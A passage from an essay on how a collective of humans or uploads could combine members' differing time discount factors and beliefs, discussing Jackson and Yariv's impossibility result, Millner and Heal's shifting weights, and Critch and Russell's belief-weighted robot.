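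The owners therefore need to remember when they made the plan. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a group can always get the highest total from a plan that depends only on the current situation and the number of steps taken so far. A computer can find this plan quickly unless some discount factors are very close together. After a limited number of steps, the plan does what the most patient member wants, and the other members' preferences only break ties. Pitis (2023) similarly concludes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that an agent that merges such goals consistently needs rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

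A dictator makes all this unnecessary. If Bob decides everything, the pair's plans are as consistent as his own, and Ann waits whenever he wants to wait. She might accept this for the hotel, but a collective that gives weight to only one member's patience hardly represents its members.

### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal found a way for everyone to keep some influence. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes a hidden assumption, which is that the group ranks its options by the same method every year. If the group gives that up, it can stick to its plans. Each member's weight has to shrink every year in proportion to that member's discount factor. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, Ann's share after t years is

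0.5ᵗ / (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)

Her influence falls from 50 percent today to 36 percent next year, 5 percent in year 5 and 0.3 percent in year 10. When the pair has to choose between 10 and 12, it waits for the 12, as planned.

Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha. They inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share, while Bertha has saved hers. A planner who started afresh with equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, who would spend that money too. Most people would probably find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her own share.

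The story is convincing because the twins have separate shares. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, finds the same shift in weights in a group that owns its capital jointly but divides what it consumes. An efficient agreement in that group gives impatient members more early on and less later. Ann and Bob, however, always get the same amount, so if no important decisions come up in the first few years, Ann loses nearly all her influence and gets nothing in return. In an upload society that lasts for centuries, the most patient member would eventually decide almost everything.

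The group also has to agree on a date to count from. For the twins, the day of the inheritance is the natural choice. But a society of uploads would keep gaining members. If new members started with full weight, Ann could regain her influence by copying herself.

### Members who expect different things

Weights may also have to change when members disagree about facts. The example in Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, is a robot that divides a cake between two people. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but one is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of it to whoever guessed the colour, each expects

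0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both prefer the bet, but a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry it out, because it would have to favour one person after seeing a red cake and the other after seeing a green one. Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct only when the members share beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the robot has to multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave to what the robot has since observed. Otherwise, a different agreement could make one member better off without making anyone worse off. After a red cake, equal weights become nine to one. After three independent observations like that, they would be 729 to one.

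This rule resembles Millner and Heal's, with accurate predictions in place of patience. It gives each member the best deal according to that member's own beliefs, which may persuade people to share an agent instead of each building their own. Critch and Russell have in mind countries that might race each other to build powerful AI systems.

But the two expectations of 27 can't both be realistic. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake gives them 40 between them. Being wrong about a colour also doesn't make the loser's hunger less important. If the bet concerned medical care for the next century, she would probably try to get out of it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the agreement works only if members stay willing to honour it after learning who won. They also assume that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree.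 Fast uploads might do better to spend a few subjective months going through the evidence together before they bet. If they came to agree, they could keep their weights fixed.

### Fast and slow uploads

Copies of one person start out equally patient, but they may not stay so in calendar time. Suppose each copy has a discount factor of 0.99 per subjective year. At 100 times human speed, a copy's discount factor per calendar year is

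0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A copy that runs at human speed still has a discount factor of 0.99. The two have the same character and the same memories up to the moment of copying, but Jackson and Yariv's theorem still applies to them. If they share a budget scheduled in calendar time, their discount factors differ more than Ann's and Bob's.

One of Hanson's typical ems runs at a thousand times human speed, so the same factor of 0.99 would halve the value of a promised benefit in about 25 days, compared with 69 years for a biological person. If biological investors lend ems the money for their hardware, the two sides may struggle to agree on whether to build a power station that takes ten years to finish.

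Changing the weights would settle this in favour of the slower copies. Suppose two copies start with equal weights, one running at human speed and the other 100 times faster. After ten calendar years, the fast copy would have about one twenty-thousandth of the slow copy's weight, although it would have lived a thousand subjective years and perhaps done most of the work.

An upload can also pause her program until the power station opens, and so experience no wait. This might suit a member with nothing to do in the meantime. But if a member's weight fell the more waiting she experienced, those who stayed awake through the decade to run things would lose influence to those who paused.

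The collective could make everyone measure delays in calendar time. That makes sense for the part of discounting that reflects risk, since a war in 2090 would destroy the power station for fast and slow uploads alike. It makes less sense for the part that reflects how unpleasant it is to wait, because a fast upload who has to wait a thousand subjective years for something can reasonably prefer something smaller now.

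### People who do not exist yet

Ann and Bob can both argue about year 10. But many of the people affected by a plan for the next century are not yet born, so nobody can interview them, scan their brains or build profiles of them.

Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens care a lot about later generations and others care little, and this mix of opinions stays the same over time. Each generation decides how much oil to extract, so it is in the position of Ann and Bob, but with new people. It may well decide to use plenty of oil itself and leave its grandchildren to be frugal, and the grandchildren will later decide the same about theirs. Shifting the weights would require the grandchildren to accept a schedule that their grandparents drew up.

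Millner and Heal describe the alternative of adding up the lifetime welfare of everybody who will ever live, with a fixed weight for each generation. People's own discount factors would then affect only how benefits are spread over their own lives. This gives consistent plans, but the living would have to set aside their opinions about how much later generations matter, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

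The argument for equal weights is that a date of birth doesn't make anyone's pain less bad. When Ann discounts her own future, she bears the consequences herself. If she applies the same factor of 0.5 to other people, sparing one person from an illness today matters as much as sparing about a million people in twenty years. Even a factor of 0.99 makes one person now count as much as 152 people in 500 years. There are good reasons to discount some future benefits. For instance, humanity may have died out by then, or people may be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. These reasons reduce the benefit we should expect, but they don't make a given amount of welfare less important.

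The main reply is that equal weights would demand too much of the living. Suppose each unit of welfare they give up provides a hundredth of a unit to each of the next thousand generations, all the same size. With equal weights, giving up 1 unit produces 10, so they ought to sacrifice nearly everything they can spare. Every later generation would face the same choice, so hardly anybody would ever enjoy the results. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year and 30 years between generations, the same sacrifice produces benefits worth less than 0.03 units, so nobody has to make it.

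I think this is a better argument for limiting how much one generation owes than for discounting the welfare of later ones. A rule that nobody has to give up more than, say, a tenth of their income would protect the living directly, without implying that an illness matters less in 2500 than today.

A collective could appoint a member to speak for later generations, as proxies do for living beings who can't state their preferences. She would know even less about their preferences than someone who speaks for a baby, because the plan she votes on may change who is born and what they grow up to like. She could still defend what nearly anybody would want, such as clean water, good health and the freedom to change course. If she didn't discount at all and the weights shifted towards more patient members, she would start with the same weight as Bob and have 99.5 percent of the weight after fifty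 years. By then some of the people she spoke for would be alive, and they might be as impatient as Ann.

Uploads could supply another kind of representative. A society could save some of its members today and restart them in a hundred years. They would have profiles and could vote before they were paused, and they would have a personal stake in the world they woke up to. But they would probably vote for a world that suited people like themselves, and those born in the meantime might want a different one.
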